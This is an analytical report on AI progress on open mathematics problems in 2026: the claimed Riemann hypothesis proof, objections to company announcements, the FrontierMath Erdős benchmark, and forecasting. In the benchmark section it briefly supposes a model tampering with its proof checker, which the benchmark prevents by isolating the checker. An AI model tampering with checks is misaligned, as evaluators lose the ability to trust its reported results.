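*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a few of the slowest runs had not finished on 22 November, but no checker had rejected the proof. It would now take an extraordinary coincidence of bugs for the proof to be wrong. The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a generalised version, which covers the functions that govern primes in evenly spaced sequences. Maier's account of the checks on that version is encouraging but less complete.

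Mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands this one, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic but said that the "required state of rigorous human understanding" was still to come, and it has not decided whether to award the prize. The mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

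### Five objections to announced solutions

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, before most of these results, Tao gave four reasons why such successes fall short of a systematic study. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't say how many attempts they made or what these cost. Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the AI. It is often unclear how much of the solution had already been published. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models usually attempt different problems, so the results don't show which model is better or when AI first became able to solve these problems.

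OpenAI's ten results of 1 August illustrate the first two objections. All were on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) noticed in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it didn't say how often it had spent that much and failed. In October OpenAI disclosed more, including an average cost per result equivalent to about three hours of its best public service. But it didn't give the computing time or the prompt for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until others can repeat it with the same model.

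Human guidance matters most for the Riemann proof. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude then got ahead of him. A different user with the same model might have made no progress. The proof shows what Claude can do with a strong number theorist rather than alone.

The objection about published literature is the hardest to settle, because a new proof can consist entirely of known techniques. In August, Schneier (2026) wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that most of AI's results were either counterexamples or new applications of existing methods. The Riemann proof may also be a new application of existing methods. Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares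 the approach to a chess computer's deep search. Combining known methods to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years is still a great achievement, but it suggests that AI will do best on problems that existing methods can solve.

### Why the failures matter

A list of solved problems doesn't show how many problems the AI systems tried. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would be far more impressive than ten from 2,000. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the August results were at most 1% to 5% of the problems OpenAI had tried, which would mean at least 200 attempts.

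In October, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9.3%. Only 127 results, or 3.2% of the problems posed, came with Lean code. The number of announced results rose 37-fold between August and October. If OpenAI solved 5% of the problems it tried in August, it tried 20 times as many in October and its success rate roughly doubled. If it solved only 1%, it tried four times as many and its success rate rose about ninefold. The guess about August's success rate is therefore too vague to show whether the increase came mainly from a better model or from more attempts.

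Even the 9.3% is hard to interpret without knowing which problems the model failed to solve. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 were obscure, and the model solved 30% of those and 2.4% of the other 3,000. It would have solved 372 in total, the same number as if it had solved 9.3% of each group, which would be far more impressive. OpenAI has published no data on the failures. Such data would be especially useful to forecasters, who could track how many of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems each later model solved.

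### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős addresses most of Tao's objections by setting the problems, budget and software in advance. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, went through the 652 still open and chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The selection reflects his own judgement, and the problems are not entirely independent, since seven concern the same kind of number set and three are alternative answers to one question about colouring the plane.

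Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access but has a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must produce a Lean proof or disproof, which a separate program checks in isolation so that the model can't tamper with the result.

| Model | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
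| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

Astra's two successes out of 68 are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10%. Repeated attempts suggest that its lead isn't luck, though these scores alone can't rule that out. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300, while the other four models failed on both.

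Epoch AI also gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts. It then solved five of the 68 problems at least once, compared with two in the benchmark run. One of the three additional problems was Erdős's "first serious problem", from 1931, about how tightly whole numbers can be packed if every selection of them has a different sum. Astra disproved his conjecture. These runs cost over $220,000 in total, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run. Astra also made 172 further attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. If it had a 5% chance per attempt, about eight or nine of those attempts should have succeeded.

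The scores probably understate what the models can do in ordinary mathematical language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof disproving the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

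Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The list includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so the 25% is not a benchmark score. In Epoch AI's tests, Astra had not solved most of the problems that were solved that autumn.

AI has progressed more slowly on FrontierMath: Open Problems. The first solution came in March 2026, when AI models proved a conjecture about hypergraphs that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but failed to prove. Brian had rated the problem only moderately interesting. By August, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. Models get four attempts at each problem, with up to a million tokens of output per attempt, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

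### Measuring the pace

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, called the October release "the Mathocalypse" in the title of his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) argued that AI had become "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". It cites dozens of problems solved within a few months, by AI alone or by people with heavy AI assistance, and above all the Riemann hypothesis. The description is fair as to speed and breadth. No mathematician could settle two of Bloom's problems in 16 hours each, or make progress in hundreds of specialist areas at once. But Astra failed on 97% of Bloom's list under test conditions, and people still choose nearly all the questions.

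djbinder also observes that mathematics is cumulative, since a proved theorem stays proved. A running total of solved problems can therefore only rise, and a rising total does not show that the pace has increased. Totals also count a neglected puzzle and the Riemann hypothesis as one each. Weighting them by importance helps only if people agree on the weights. Mowshowitz quotes an exercise in which two AI models ranked the leading mathematical discoveries of the past three years. The October release made up 81% of the top results in one ranking and 59% in the other. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, adds up the years each problem had been open and arrives at 26,000, but that total includes unconfirmed claims and rewards problems that were merely old.

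A list of problems fixed in advance is a better measure. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used five such lists, including Hilbert's problems of 1900 and 100 problems by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green. From January to mid-August 2026, AI helped to solve two problems on these lists and half of a third. METR calls this measure crude and concludes that an acceleration is likely but hard to quantify.

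Bloom's 68 problems allow a rougher but more current estimate. From January 2024 to August 2025, mostly before AI contributed much, 111 problems on his website changed from open to solved, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). If about 750 were open during that time, roughly 0.7% were solved each month. At that rate, about one of the 68 would have been solved between August and the end of October. Instead, 17 were solved, even though Bloom had picked hard ones. Some of the difference must come from companies' attention and money, and a single release accounts for much of it. The difference is strong evidence of a jump, but not of a steady new rate.

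### Whether exam scores predicted this

When Epoch AI launched its benchmark of open problems in early 2026, it predicted that AI systems would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, based on their progress on very hard questions with known answers (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*). AI systems did so within months. Epoch AI did not forecast how many problems would be solved or how important they would be, and no one could have worked that out from the scores on those questions.

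| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 88% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% |

A rise from 75% to 88% on Tier 4 made no visible difference on the Erdős problems. OpenAI's famous unit distance result also came in May, more than three months before Astra saturated Tier 4, though OpenAI produced it with an internal model whose test scores it had not published.

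The S-curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index can turn Astra's 3% into a forecast, but only if its steepness is taken from another benchmark. If scores on the Erdős problems rise as steeply as those on Tier 4, the best model should reach 50% after another 10 points of ability, which would take about nine months at the recent rate. With ARC-AGI's steepness it would take about 14 months, and with WeirdML's about three years. This method can't give a date for a model that scores 0%.

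### Forecasting the fall of a named problem

Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were far too late. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the forecast on the site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July 2026 and still about 2035 just before the announcement. Tao suggested 2050 only 35 days before the announcement. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year. That was a much better forecast, since events with a 10% chance do happen.

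If the chance of a solution is the same every day, a median date m years away implies a probability of 1 − 2^(−t/m) that the problem is solved within t years. A median nine years away implies about 0.8% for the next 40 days, and one 24 years away implies about 0.3%. When asked about a 40-day window shortly before the announcement, Claude gave 0.05%, which implies a median about 150 years away on the same assumption. It also called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later recognised that one of its mistakes was ignoring the possibility that somebody was asking because the proof already existed.

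A few people got the date nearly right. Matt Schwartz won an even-money bet, made in December 2024, that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and a piece of fiction from July 2026 had the hypothesis being settled on 21 November. But people remember these forecasts because they came true, which is the same reporting bias that Tao described.

A better forecast would start from how quickly AI systems solve comparable problems on a list fixed in advance, then allow for the easier ones being solved first. If half of Bloom's 68 problems each had a 45% chance of being solved each quarter and the other half a 5% chance, AI systems would solve about 17 in the first quarter, as happened, but only about ten in the second. The average chance per remaining problem would drop from 25% to 20%. Better models would raise that chance, but a forecaster who knew only the first quarter's total couldn't tell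 which effect would be larger.

The next kind of evidence is specific to the problem, and the Riemann hypothesis had several such signs. Anthropic had published an attempt by Claude in August, so at least one company was trying. On 6 October OpenAI announced that the zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip, where mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Alpöge's timeline begins that day and ends on 16 November. These signs justified a much earlier date than 2050, but not a confident forecast for 2026, because partial results on other famous problems have gone decades without leading to a full solution.

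People can also overreact to a surprise. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the prediction-market odds that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and the jump was too large. The proof is good evidence that AI can solve very hard problems, but it is little evidence about P versus NP, where nobody knows whether the necessary ideas already exist.
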